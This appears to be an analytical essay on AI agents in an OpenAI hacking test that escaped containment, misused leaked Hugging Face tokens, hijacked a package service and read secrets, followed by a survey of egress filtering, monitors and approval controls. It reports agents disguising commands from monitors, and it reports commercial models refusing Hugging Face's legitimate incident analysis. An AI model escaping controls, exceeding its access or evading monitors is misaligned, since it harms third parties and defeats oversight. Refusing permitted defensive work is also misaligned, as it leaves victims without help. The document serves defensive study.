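OpenAI's agents had been misusing Hugging Face accounts since May. On 13 May, an agent in a training run used a leaked user token to look for a missing file on Hugging Face. On 26 May, agents found six more leaked tokens and used them to create a repository and set up a relay for web traffic on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI worked this out only after the July attack, and it has no evidence that the May incidents are connected to that attack.

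It did have other warnings at the time:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents on the internet when they should not have been.
- On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.
- On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the package service. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software.

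The people leading the July response did not know the message board existed or why it mattered, although responders had found it eight days earlier. They fixed the package service, and the tests started again on 7 July.

These were reasonable repairs to OpenAI's own systems. But agents with unauthorised internet access also endanger third parties, so before the restart it would have been worth checking which outside addresses they had contacted. That check might have led OpenAI to the activity on Hugging Face in May.

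OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August that differ slightly on how serious the lapse was. OpenAI concedes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but says in the shorter post that they "should have".

### Models that refused to help the victim

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze, too many to read by hand. It first sent the attack data to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

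It was almost impossible for the filters to distinguish a responder from an attacker, because a responder who wants to know what malicious code does has to submit the same code that an attacker would. The result was still perverse, because OpenAI had turned off the filters for the agents that carried out the attack, while another company's filters hindered Hugging Face when it tried to understand the attack.

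Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. Hugging Face reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that no stolen credentials left its systems. Open-weight models can run without a provider, which makes hostile users hard to stop but helped Hugging Face in this case.

Hugging Face does not want providers to drop their filters. It advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves, and to test it before they need it. This is good advice for a technology company, but the owner of a small website is unlikely to have the hardware or staff to follow it. If attacked, that owner would need providers to verify them and unlock the models within hours. OpenAI gave Hugging Face this kind of access through a programme for trusted defenders, but only after the attack.

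### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, removed the package service from the affected research environment and denied all outbound network access there. It has since started allowing connections to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk tests are not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that stores copies of web pages for specific uses.

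For high-risk and untrusted code, the sandbox and the wider network around it now enforce these limits separately, and OpenAI has added controls to stop an agent from changing either layer. This addresses the weakness that let the agents out in July, when a flaw in a single service was enough. The second layer helps only if the same flaw can't let an agent through both, so any service that both layers trust would recreate the weakness.

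In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls an exclusive focus on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. Anthropic's experiments with impossible tasks suggest that this is worth doing.

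The other main change is a set of monitors that read the agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI is also building a tool that can halt every test of a given type at once, and a system that ends a test if nobody answers the alert.

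If everything works, a dangerous run should stop within about an hour of detection. On 19 July, OpenAI took more than five and a half hours from the alert to the first shutdowns, and in that time the agents read 956 of its stored secrets. A one-hour response would also have made a big difference to Hugging Face. The agents first extracted credentials from one of its workers at 04:38 on 11 July and shared them 26 minutes later. A response triggered by that theft would have come too late to prevent either, but it could have stopped the agents before they ran their first command there at 16:07.

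#### Two estimates of how well the safeguards work

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans, but there are three reasons not to rely on it too heavily.

OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying this incident, so it was testing them on a case where it already knew what they should find. Future agents may behave differently or write less about what they are doing.

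Monitoring also requires an accurate record. In about 7% of the transcripts they checked, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their commands, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. The two findings are hard to reconcile, and Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publishing. Their review also did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies.

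An alert "more than a day" before the Hugging Face breach might have come too late to warn the other victims. The agents took over the Modal customer's application at 08:30 on 9 July, about 44 hours before they extracted anything from Hugging Face.

For the second estimate, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its coding product, instead of the simple instructions it normally gives research models. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the exercise fell to less than 1% of the baseline.

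That is a large effect for a change that takes little effort, but the number of attacks that remain still depends on how many agents are running. If about 700 agents joined the July attack, a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven. Seven might have been enough to start a break-in, because a single agent found the 14 Hugging Face tokens and gave them to the rest. But much of the agents' progress came from sharing discoveries, and seven agents might never have found one another.

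The estimate is most relevant to ordinary customers, whose agents run with these protections by default. It is less reassuring to outsiders worried about hostile operators, who can leave out Codex's instructions by calling a model from their own software. Those operators would still face OpenAI's filters against hacking requests. OpenAI has to turn those filters off to test a model's full hacking ability, but it could still instruct the model to stay within the exercise.

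#### Which remedies protect outsiders

Most of the changes help OpenAI as well as outsiders, which makes them more likely to last.

| Remedy | Whom it mainly protects |
| --- | --- |
| Denying outbound access by default, with two network layers | Outsiders; it also stops agents from looking up answers |
| Monitoring agents' reasoning and pausing suspicious runs | Outsiders and OpenAI |
| Locking away the research model | Outsiders and OpenAI |
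| Rebuilding servers, replacing keys and strengthening virtual machines | OpenAI, and outsiders only if an agent would have used those systems to get out |
| Reporting the flaws in the package service to JFrog | Other organisations that run the same software |
| Giving Hugging Face access to models for cyber defence | Hugging Face, after the attack |

The reports to JFrog have probably helped the largest number of third parties. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, notes that JFrog's next release credits OpenAI staff with finding eight security flaws. Every customer who installs the update benefits.

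OpenAI bears most of the burden of the network limits, which it has acknowledged slow its research. It accepted that burden only after a public disaster, despite warnings in May and June, when the agents' known damage was still confined to its own systems.

Outsiders have gained no new powers. OpenAI's plan makes someone responsible for coordinating notices to affected parties "where appropriate", and OpenAI decides when that is. The plan does not set up a contact point where a victim could ask whether an attack came from one of OpenAI's tests, or have the test stopped while staff investigated. With such a contact point, Hugging Face could have sent OpenAI the name of the storage account on 13 July.

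## Outbound filtering in malware research, and its use for agents

Malware researchers faced this problem about two decades before AI developers did. To study a botnet, a researcher infects a computer and watches what the malware does. Most malware does little until it contacts its command server for instructions, so the researcher learns almost nothing if the computer has no internet access. But if it has full access, it will send spam, attack websites and infect other people's computers.

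Many researchers did little about the risk to other machines. In *GQ*, Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues (2011) quote the developers of one analysis system, who only acknowledged that using it "might cause some harm to other machines". Another team stopped analysing new malware because even a harmless-looking message to a botnet could prompt other infected machines to send harmful traffic. Kreibich and colleagues instead built GQ, a "farm" of infected machines with tightly controlled internet access, and ran it for six years.

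### Six ways to treat an outgoing connection

Each infected machine in GQ had its own isolated network segment, and the only route to the internet ran through a central gateway. Every new connection went through the same steps:

1. The malware tried to connect to an outside address.
2. The gateway passed the connection to a separate containment server, with a note of which machine had started it and where it was going.
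3. The containment server looked up the policy for that machine and returned one of six verdicts.
4. The gateway carried out the verdict. If the verdict was to rewrite the traffic, everything in the connection passed through the containment server.

A safety filter also capped the rate of connections, both overall and to any single address. All six verdicts have a counterpart for agents.

| Verdict | What happened to the malware's connection | A counterpart for an agent |
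| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward | It went through unchanged | Letting the agent download a software package |
| Limit | It went through at a reduced rate | Capping requests to the museum's website |
| Drop | The gateway discarded it | Refusing any address that is not on an allowlist |
| Redirect | It went to a different machine from the one the malware chose | Sending package requests to the operator's own copy of the collection |
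| Reflect | It went to a fake service inside the farm | Delivering the agent's emails to a test mailbox |
| Rewrite | The containment server changed the content on the way | Removing a login that the operator did not issue |

The researchers started each policy by letting nothing out. They rerouted all traffic to a server that accepted anything and gave no meaningful reply, then read what the malware had tried to send. Once they could tell which connections fetched commands, they allowed those as narrowly as possible. For example, they might allow only GET requests, which ask a web server for data, and only for pages with similar addresses, because the malware might also use ordinary web requests to attack websites. Then they ran the malware again and refined the policy.

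In one of GQ's activity reports, a machine infected with the spam program Grum made 682 connections to its command server, and GQ forwarded them. The machine also made 144,997 connections to send email, and GQ reflected them all to a fake mail server. The malware kept working, but fewer than one in 200 of its connections left the farm.

Blocking traffic by default also caught attacks that nobody expected. In 2008 the team ran machines that relayed orders for the Storm botnet. Articles at the time often said these relays did not attack anyone themselves, but the team still blocked everything except the orders. That June, the fake server began receiving attempts to log in to other people's file servers and plant malicious code in web pages. A policy based on Storm's reputation would have let those attempts through. AISI relied on the record of earlier models in much the same way.

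Even a single harmless message can get a research network blacklisted. In 2009 a spam program called Waledac stopped working because GQ's fake mail server did not greet it the way Google's did. The team allowed one test email to a real Google server, and a blacklist soon listed the farm's addresses. The malware had introduced itself with a distinctive word that Google recognised. The team stopped allowing such messages and changed the fake server to fetch the real server's greeting and pass it on to the malware.

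Kreibich and colleagues conclude that an experiment may fail if the malware notices its confinement, but tight containment can guarantee the safety of others. Their evidence for the guarantee is their own experience, including how rarely anyone blacklisted them. They had no tool to check that a policy did what they intended. They also wrote each policy by hand, for five or six experiments at a time with at most about a dozen machines each. Writing policies by hand would be hard for thousands of agents that each have a different task.

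The researchers also had a selfish reason to be careful, which an agent's operator may not have. A leak could bring abuse complaints or legal trouble, and being blacklisted could ruin their measurements.

### Limits on how many strangers a machine can contact

The Honeynet Project, a group that left vulnerable computers online to study the people who broke into them, used a simpler method. Its *Know Your Enemy* papers report that its first such computer blocked all outgoing connections. After fifteen minutes, the intruder realised something was wrong, wiped the disk and left. The group then found that allowing five to ten outgoing connections was enough to keep intruders interested.

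By 2005 the Honeynet Project was distributing software with default daily limits of 15 outbound connections over TCP (which carries most web and email traffic), 20 over UDP, 50 over ICMP (which carries network diagnostics), and 15 of any other kind. The software also compared outgoing traffic with a list of known attacks, and could block matching traffic or alter it so that the attack arrived but failed. The limits alone were not enough, because a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, could still infect third parties' machines with its first 15 connections. Checking traffic against the list did not stop new attacks.

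A coding agent could easily use up a limit of 15 connections in its first few minutes. A better model for agents is the virus throttle, which delays connections to new machines instead of blocking them. Williamson proposed it in *Throttling Viruses* (2002) after observing that an infected computer contacts as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one mostly returns to the same few.

Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, describe a version that worked as follows:

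- The throttle keeps a list of the last five addresses the computer contacted, and lets any connection to them through at once.
- When the list is full, a connection to any other address waits in a queue.
- Once a second, the throttle releases the connection at the front of the queue and adds its address to the list in place of the oldest.
- If 100 connections are waiting, the throttle blocks all new ones.

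If a worm tries to contact *r* new machines a second, the queue grows by about *r* − 1 a second, so the throttle should stop the worm after roughly 100 / (*r* − 1) seconds. At *r* = 20, the formula gives 5.3 seconds. The researchers measured 5.4 seconds, and the worm made five connections in that time. The throttle stopped Nimda, a fast real-world worm, in a quarter of a second. At *r* = 2, the worm lasted 106 seconds and made 104 connections, according to an article by Williamson and three colleagues in the March 2003 issue of Virus Bulletin. A worm that contacts only one new machine a second never triggers the block, although it can still reach 3,600 machines an hour.

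The throttle rarely delayed its users. In a two-month trial with three people, about 98% of connections went through without delay, and the longest delay was five seconds, which happened once in more than 80,000 connections. The *Virus Bulletin* article calls the throttle "an altruistic idea" because it benefits other people. A throttled machine can still catch a virus but will not pass it on. Throttles also had to be widespread to work. Nimda took about 20 minutes to infect a test network of 16 machines, and installing throttles on half of them did not slow it down.

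The throttle would not have protected the museum from the agent's flood of page requests. After the first request, the museum's address would be on the list of recent contacts, and every later request would go straight through. A cap on requests to each address, like the one in GQ's safety filter, would have worked. A cap of one request every two seconds would limit the agent to 1,800 an hour, half of what the museum's server can handle, and the agent would still finish collecting the opening hours.

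Neither limit would have stopped the worst attack in AISI's test, which needed only a code submission, a second account and a few emails. Limits on volume protect outsiders from floods of traffic and mass scanning, but not from an agent that slowly attacks a single victim.

### Choosing where an agent may connect

Egress control for agents also usually blocks outbound traffic by default and allows only a list of domains. Docker warns that its default list includes broad entries, such as one covering every address under googleapis.com, which allows access to far more than Google's AI services. Allowlists vary a lot in length. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents under strict security rules, uses a fixed list of 205 domains adapted from the defaults for the web version of Anthropic's Claude Code.

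*Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare, gives each agent role its own list of allowed addresses. Its research and development agents can contact only Anthropic's model, GitHub's API, and a project tracker. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) gives each task its own list. Shorter lists expose fewer third parties, but someone has to write them and handle the exceptions.

Some agents have no outbound filter. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial platform, tested in 2025, that ran agents' code with no outbound restrictions. The platform's developers had assumed that customers would add safeguards before using their agents for real work. Pirch and colleagues also find that only some agents implement even basic network filtering. Researchers have neglected the subject too. *The Balkanization of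 Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveys 39 papers on the security of running coding agents, and only one of them is mainly about egress control.

A filter is useless if the agent can switch it off. Williamson's group worried about this in 2003, because some viruses had begun to disable security software, and suggested moving the throttle off the computer and into the network. The experiments in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) had the same problem with self-spreading agents, which on several occasions modified their own code after a failed attack. The outbound filter therefore ran on the host, outside the agents' virtual machines, along with a program that restored the filter's settings if anything changed them.

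Raftari gives operators similar advice and adds that they should treat package services, like the one that let OpenAI's agents out, as security boundaries.

### Checking what a request does

A filter that examines only connections has little information with which to judge them. *AgentBouncer* (2026) points out that installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker can both appear as an encrypted connection to an IP address. Its solution is to block every outside connection except those that pass through a proxy, which checks each request's full URL, its content and its method, which indicates whether the request fetches or sends data.

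*Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model with many sandboxes, describes such a proxy in use. The proxy's rules can allow one part of a website and block the rest. When it blocks a request, it returns the reason, so the agent's tools fail at once instead of waiting. It can also log what it would have blocked without blocking anything, which lets the operator quickly refine a policy as the GQ team did.

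The operator can also control the logins an agent uses. After a hijacked Cowork agent used an attacker's key to upload a user's files, Anthropic added a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the token the company issued for that session. The proxy runs inside the agent's virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. An agent that took full control of the virtual machine might therefore be able to get around the proxy.

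Restricting logins could also protect outsiders. A proxy that removed every login the operator had not issued would have made the second account in AISI's test useless.

Some traffic never reaches the operator's proxy. Model providers offer tools such as web search and code execution that run on the providers' own servers, so an agent can use them to contact websites and bother third parties even if the operator has a very strict allowlist. *Who Grades the Agent?* closes this gap by forwarding only plain requests for the model's output.

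### A download and an attack at the same site

Suppose an operator asks an agent to fix a fault in the company's software, which uses a library that volunteers maintain on GitHub. An allowlist that includes GitHub lets the agent download the library, which it needs to do. But if the agent misjudges its task or follows hidden instructions, the same allowlist would also let it submit malicious code to the volunteers, as Mythos 5 did.

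Downloading an archive of the library takes an HTTP GET request, while submitting code takes a POST request, which sends data. A read-only rule that permits GET and refuses POST therefore allows the download and stops the attack.

The rule also blocks a lot of ordinary work. The agent can't upload its fix to the company's own project on GitHub. It can't even copy the library with Git, the standard tool for the job, because Git sends the list of versions to download in a POST request. A finer rule also checks the path, the part of the web address after the domain, and allows POST requests only for Git downloads and for the company's own projects.

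| What the agent tries to do | Allowlist only | Read-only rule | Method and path rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Download the library as an archive | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Copy the library with Git | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Upload a fix to the company's own project | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Submit malicious code to the volunteers | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Submit a genuine fix to the volunteers | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
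| Request the same page thousands of times | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The finer rule restores everything the operator needs for its own software. It still blocks the genuine fix, which is a loss because open-source projects depend on contributions from strangers. No rule about domains, methods or paths can allow the genuine fix and block the malicious one, because the two requests differ only in what the code does.

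I would expect most operators to accept that loss.

Sending patches to strangers is rarely a coding agent's main task. In AISI's test, a read-only rule would have let the agents download their tools while blocking code submissions and most account sign-ups. It would also have made the test a less realistic imitation of a human attacker.

These rules belong in the proxy rather than in a list of forbidden commands. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* cites a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which 69.0% to 98.6% were easy to bypass, depending on the type of bypass. Eykholt and colleagues bypassed such a list in a commercial product by using permitted commands that can launch other commands.

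### What happens when researchers measure the filters

In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) measured how much useful work such controls prevent. Their agent performed small programming tasks, some of which required it to upload a report to an approved service. In the attacks, text that the agent read during the task contained instructions to do something harmful, such as sending a secret to the same service. The two main experiments had 110 and 300 runs.

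A strict sandbox with no network access prevented all the harm the researchers measured, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in the first experiment and 12 of 24 in the second. They then added a program on the host that delivered any request addressed to the approved service. The uploads worked again, but the program also delivered the secrets because it checked only the destination.

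Next, they made the program refuse any upload that contained a complete line from a file of secrets. The agent completed all the harmless tasks, but two attacks in the larger experiment got through by sending the secret value without the rest of its line. In a separate test of 12 runs, the program accepted only a report that matched the expected text exactly. This rule stopped both attacks but also rejected both harmless reports because their formatting differed. A version that ignored formatting differences accepted the harmless reports and still stopped the attacks, but it was tested in only four runs.

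These experiments were small and used a single model, and the attackers did not adapt to the defences, so the success rates may not carry over to other systems. The destination check's failure is more general, because a rule that ignores content will let a secret through to an allowed destination whichever model sends it.

The model's own judgement cannot replace a filter. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a set of instructions that included sending login details to an outside address. The agent sent the details in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have helped, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the login details out of the agent's reach.

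### Harm inside a permitted message

A filter can search for a secret because the operator knows what it looks like. Most harm to outsiders involves no fixed text that a filter could match. Fake reviews, threatening emails and malicious code submissions consist of ordinary language or code, sent through channels that are also used for useful work.

Kreibich and colleagues foresaw this limit in 2011. They believed they could run malware safely until its attacks and its orders became too blended to separate meaningfully. Most malware of the time used a distinctive format for its orders, so GQ could forward the orders and reflect everything else. With agents, the useful message and the harmful one may have the same format, destination and author.

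The best response is to control the agent's actions instead of trying to judge its text. The operator decides what an agent may do to outsiders, and blocks or holds everything else. For email, the operator needs a list of permitted recipients, because an approved mail server will deliver to anybody. Pirch and colleagues recommend applying the same controls to browsing, messaging, email and shell commands, since harm blocked in one channel can get through a gap in another. For routine reports, a fixed format leaves little room for harmful content.

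During tests, the operator can connect the agent to fake services instead of real third parties. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) studied agents that sometimes behaved destructively after ordinary errors. When reviewers asked about third parties, the researchers checked every outbound connection and found no unauthorised contact. They still released their code with outbound connections off by default and their own websites as the targets. But they could not afford to host a copy of the whole internet, and a crude imitation may change an agent's behaviour, as one did with Waledac. Fake services also can't be used for real work such as emailing customers, because the messages have to reach them.

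For real work, the remaining option is to have a person approve each message before it is sent. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends requiring new approval each time an agent asks to break a default restriction, because an attacker could later exploit a saved approval. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) requires approval whenever a sandboxed agent needs any internet access.

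Approval soon becomes a formality when people are asked for it often, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. It would be better to ask only about actions that affect outsiders. If an agent makes 500 outbound requests during a task and three of them publish something or contact a stranger, a person can reasonably read those three.

The person also has to see exactly what the agent will send. Eykholt and colleagues hid instructions in a GitHub post so that they were invisible on the displayed page but present in the text the agent read. The same trick could hide part of an outgoing post from the approver, so the approval screen should show the raw text.

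Even a careful approver works for the operator. They will probably stop an agent from sending malware in the company's name, but they may be happy to approve another unsolicited sales email.

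## Filtering forged internet traffic at its source

An agent's operator pays for outbound limits that protect strangers, and internet providers have long faced the same problem. Since 2000 they have had a simple way to stop forged traffic from leaving their networks, but it helps everyone on the internet except the provider that installs it. Roughly a quarter of the networks researchers test still let forged traffic out.

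### How a forged address multiplies an attack

Data crosses the internet in small packets, each carrying the addresses of its sender and its destination. Routers normally look only at the destination address when forwarding a packet, so a computer can list any address as the sender's, much as anyone can write a false return address on an envelope.

Attackers flood a victim with traffic by sending requests to public servers with the victim's address as the sender. The servers then send their answers to the victim. If the answers are larger than the requests, the victim receives more traffic than the attacker sent. The amplification factor is the ratio of answer size to request size. *Aliens Among Us* (Anghel, Gañán and colleagues, 2026) gives a factor of up to 650 for SNMP, a protocol for managing network devices.

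Suppose an attacker sends 2,000 forged requests a second, each of 100 bytes. That is 1.6 megabits a second, which a slow home connection can manage. If the answers are 650 times as large as the requests, the victim receives just over 1,000 megabits a second, enough to fill a fast office connection. If the answers are only 10 times as large, the victim receives 16 megabits a second.

The attacker's own address appears in neither the victim's records nor the servers' records. The victim's records list the addresses of the servers, whose owners probably know nothing about the attack, and the servers' records list the victim's address.

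### A filter that protects everyone else

*Network Ingress Filtering* (Ferguson and Senie, 2000) sets out the remedy, which engineers call BCP 38 ("Best Current Practice"). A network's routers check the sender's address on every outgoing packet and drop the packet if the address does not belong to the network or its customers. Engineers can maintain a list of valid addresses by hand, or have the router check whether it would send a reply back the way the packet came.

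A rule against forged source addresses is much easier to write than most rules for agents, because the router doesn't have to determine what a packet is for. A legitimate packet almost never carries somebody else's address. The main exception is a customer with two providers, who may send packets through one provider from addresses that only the other has on record.

Providers have little incentive to filter forged traffic. Lone, Korczyński and colleagues (2020) point out in *SAVing the Internet* that the provider pays for the engineers' time while the benefit goes to victims elsewhere. Forged packets make up too little of a provider's traffic to cost it much. Customers can't see whether their provider filters, so filtering doesn't improve its reputation. Attackers can also move to a network that doesn't filter.

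### Two decades of measurements

Nobody can confirm from outside that a network filters its outgoing traffic, so researchers need a computer inside it. The Spoofer project, now run by the research group CAIDA at the University of California San Diego, has recruited volunteers since 2005. *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019) describes how each volunteer installs a program that sends forged packets to the project's servers. If the packets arrive, the network's filtering has a gap. Since 2016 the program has repeated the test every week and whenever the computer joins a new network, which raised the average number of test sessions from 174 a month to more than 10,000.

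The table shows the share of networks with at least one gap. The first column leaves out tests from behind a router that shares one address among several devices, as many homes and offices have. Such a router usually blocks or rewrites forged packets itself, which hides whether the provider filters them. IPv4 and IPv6 are the older and newer systems of internet addresses. The last row is calculated from the counts in CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing*, a live page that covers the past year's tests.

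| Tests | IPv4, without address-sharing routers | All IPv4 | IPv6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First week of May 2006 | 20.4% | not reported | not reported |
| Year to August 2019 | 30.5% | 25.2% | 32.1% |
| Latest year | 26.0% | 21.6% | 29.0% |

Luckie and colleagues concluded in 2019 that filtering had not generally improved since 2006. The share of networks with a gap had risen, though a year of testing will find more gaps than a week. The share of tested address blocks with no filtering had fallen slightly, from 18.3% to 14.9%. The figures have fallen slightly since 2019, but different volunteers test different networks each year, so a drop of three or four points may not reflect better filtering.

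The true situation is probably worse, because people who care about security are more likely to volunteer. Anghel and colleagues looked for networks that passed on packets from private addresses, which should never appear on the public internet. The Spoofer project had tested some of these networks, and more than half of those had passed. Some that passed may filter their own customers' traffic properly but still carry such packets for other networks.

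*Source Address Validation Deployment Status* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) reports a much higher share of networks without filtering, 85.8% of the IPv4 networks measured for January 2026. But the study relied partly on remote methods that can detect networks that don't filter but not those that do, so its figure is not comparable with Spoofer's.

### What persuasion achieved

At first, the Spoofer team privately emailed networks that failed its test. It had sent 1,877 emails by December 2018 and rarely got an answer. The emails went out in bursts, but repairs neither surged after a burst nor slowed when the team stopped writing.

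Public naming looked more promising. In April 2018 the team began posting monthly lists of failing networks to regional mailing lists for network engineers. Repairs rose from 10.6 to 21.5 a month. In Brazil, 21% of failing networks made a repair in the year before the postings began there and 31% in the year after.

A randomised trial then cast doubt on that result. In *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators*, Lone, Frik and colleagues (2022) used misconfigured devices inside networks, instead of volunteers, to identify 2,320 operators whose networks let forged packets out. They notified all but a control group, by private email, through national computer emergency teams or on public mailing lists. Some messages added that 75% of operators already filtered, and others asked recipients to reciprocate by filtering their own traffic.

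No type of message clearly worked better than sending none. Public naming in Brazil did marginally better (*p* = 0.049), but the researchers made so many comparisons that chance could easily explain the result. Networks in the control group improved too, which suggests that many of the repairs in 2018 would have happened anyway.

CAIDA still names networks every month. Its *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) lists six networks in the United States and Canada that appear to have fixed the problem. Its *Spoofer Report for NLNOG for Feb 2026* (2026) lists none in the Netherlands, and the networks it names include one that first failed the test in March 2017.

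#### Pledges and rules

Since 2014, operators have also been able to join MANRS, a set of voluntary norms for internet routing security. By August 2019, 159 members had publicly committed to filtering. When members tested their own networks, apparently as part of joining, only 11% failed. But in tests run from behind address-sharing routers, probably by ordinary visitors, 25% failed, about the same as the 22% for networks in general.

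The newer figures are better for MANRS. Wang and colleagues found consistent filtering at 37.5% of members and 10.1% of other networks, but they do not claim that membership caused the difference. Networks that already filter have an easy reason to join. Only 1.6% of the internet's networks are members.

None of the American attempts at regulation that Luckie and colleagues describe led to a requirement. The National Science Foundation encouraged universities applying for network grants to address forged traffic and test their networks. Of the 22 that won grants in 2014 and 2016, only four ran the test while preparing their applications, and three still had gaps in 2019. According to an anecdote the researchers heard, a filtering requirement nearly made it into the federal government's rules for buying cloud services, but cloud providers objected that it was "too hard to implement". Many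 of those providers earn money from the problem by selling protection against flooding attacks.

#### Self-interest is not enough either

A provider can also filter out incoming packets whose forged source addresses belong to its own network. Although this protects the provider itself, 67.0% of the IPv4 networks tested in the year to August 2019 had a gap in this filter, far more than had a gap in the outbound filter.

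Private emails seemed to help here, because repairs fell to about one a month after the emails stopped. That drop fits the incentive, but the large number of gaps does not. Operators who answered a survey after the 2022 trial blamed a lack of time and technical expertise, and about half said they planned to filter eventually.

Luckie and colleagues therefore think the filter is likely to reach the remaining networks only if manufacturers sell equipment with it already on. They mention that even the temporary wireless networks at internet engineers' own meetings often lack it. Staff turn it on after a private warning, but the problem recurs at another meeting a few months later.

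### Why providers blocked port 25

Another outbound rule, blocking port 25, had more success. Mail servers pass messages to one another through this port, a numbered channel reserved for the purpose. In the early 2000s, infected home computers used it to deliver spam directly to recipients' mail servers. The industry group M3AAWG told providers to block the port for customers without permission to run a mail server. Those customers send email through a different port after logging in to a mail service, and most never notice the change.

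M3AAWG's *Best Common Practices for Managing Port 25 for IP Networks* (2005, updated in 2023) appeals almost entirely to the provider's interests. Customers with infected computers call for help, and one call can cost more than a month of that customer's fees. Recipients of the spam complain. Worst of all, other mail services may put the provider's whole network on a blocklist and refuse its email, including email from customers who have done nothing wrong. M3AAWG adds that governments would have considered regulation more seriously if the industry had not acted.

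Blocklists work on spam because a server sending email has to receive the other server's replies, so it can't forge its IP address. The recipient therefore knows which network to refuse, even without knowing whose computer sent the spam. Forged packets don't show where they came from, so nobody can use a blocklist to punish the network that sent them.

The evidence that port 25 blocking worked comes mainly from organisations that promote it, and they give no figures. M3AAWG reports that providers of all sizes have adopted its practices and sent less spam without losing many customers. But in *The well-behaved ISP's role in spamfight* (2017), a mailing-list discussion, one contributor writes that the rule "has not been widely adopted", except mainly by large consumer providers in the United States. He says this is because business customers want to control their own email and providers don't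 like to annoy customers who pay on time.

Spamhaus, which publishes widely used blocklists, thinks the rule solved the largest spam problem for a while. According to its *Don't allow your network to pollute the internet*, the problem is now bigger than ever, because many networks that share addresses among customers have left port 25 open, and infected phones and other devices send spam through it. Spamhaus has blocklisted many addresses belonging to mobile networks that did this. Some providers evidently leave the port open despite the threat of refused mail, perhaps because few mobile customers send email directly, so few are affected when the network's addresses are blocklisted.

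### A default limit for agents

Cloud hosts, which rent out the computers that many agents run on, could apply a comparable rule to agents, as could platforms that run agents on their own servers. By default, they might cap how fast each customer's machines can send requests to any one outside address and how many new addresses those machines can contact in an hour. Customers who need more could ask for an exception, as customers with mail servers do.

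| Question | Forged packets | Spam through port 25 | Agents, with a limit set by the host or platform |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where is the control point? | The network where the packet starts | The spammer's internet provider | The cloud host or agent platform |
| Who pays, and who benefits? | The network pays and strangers benefit | The provider pays, but keeps its own mail flowing | The host and some customers pay, and strangers benefit |
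| Must someone identify the operator first? | No | No | No |
| Is it fast enough? | Yes, it stops the first packet | Yes, it stops the first message | Yes for floods, but it would not stop a single harmful message |
| Does it work against hostile operators and open-weight models? | Yes, until the attacker changes networks | Yes, until the spammer changes networks or uses a mail account | Yes, until the operator changes hosts or uses their own machine |

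The last row is somewhat encouraging because a hostile operator cannot remove a limit that the host enforces in its own network, and the limit applies whatever model the agent uses.

The owners of small websites, such as the museum, would gain most, because they would not have to notice a flood or contact anyone about it. The host would have to build the limits and handle requests for exceptions. The limits would inconvenience customers with an honest need for heavy traffic, such as a researcher archiving thousands of web pages, but most agents would probably never reach a sensible cap.

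Cloud hosts can filter outgoing traffic. Wang and colleagues tested 37 address blocks belonging to DigitalOcean, which rents out cloud computers, and found that it dropped forged packets in all of them. But capping ordinary traffic would inconvenience some paying customers, while filtering forged packets inconveniences almost nobody. If a quarter of networks still haven't fully adopted the filter after 26 years, few hosts are likely to adopt the cap voluntarily.

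#### Making the host feel the cost

Unlike the sender of forged packets, an agent that reads a page or submits code needs a reply, so it has to use a working address, as a spammer does. Websites could therefore refuse traffic from hosts that let agents misbehave, and those hosts' other customers would complain or leave.

The museum is too small to do this alone. Mail providers gave in because large mail services and shared blocklists acted for millions of recipients at once. Companies that screen traffic for many websites could play that role for agents, as could sites that agents can hardly do without. GitHub is the obvious candidate, because a coding platform would quickly lose customers if its agents could not reach it.

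This would work less well than it did for email. An agent on a programmer's laptop uses the same home or office address as the people around it, so a website that blocked the address would also block those people. The address doesn't reveal which company supplied the model, so model providers wouldn't face the pressure unless they ran the agents on their own servers. An operator can also hide the address by using a relay, as the agent in AISI's test did with Tor.

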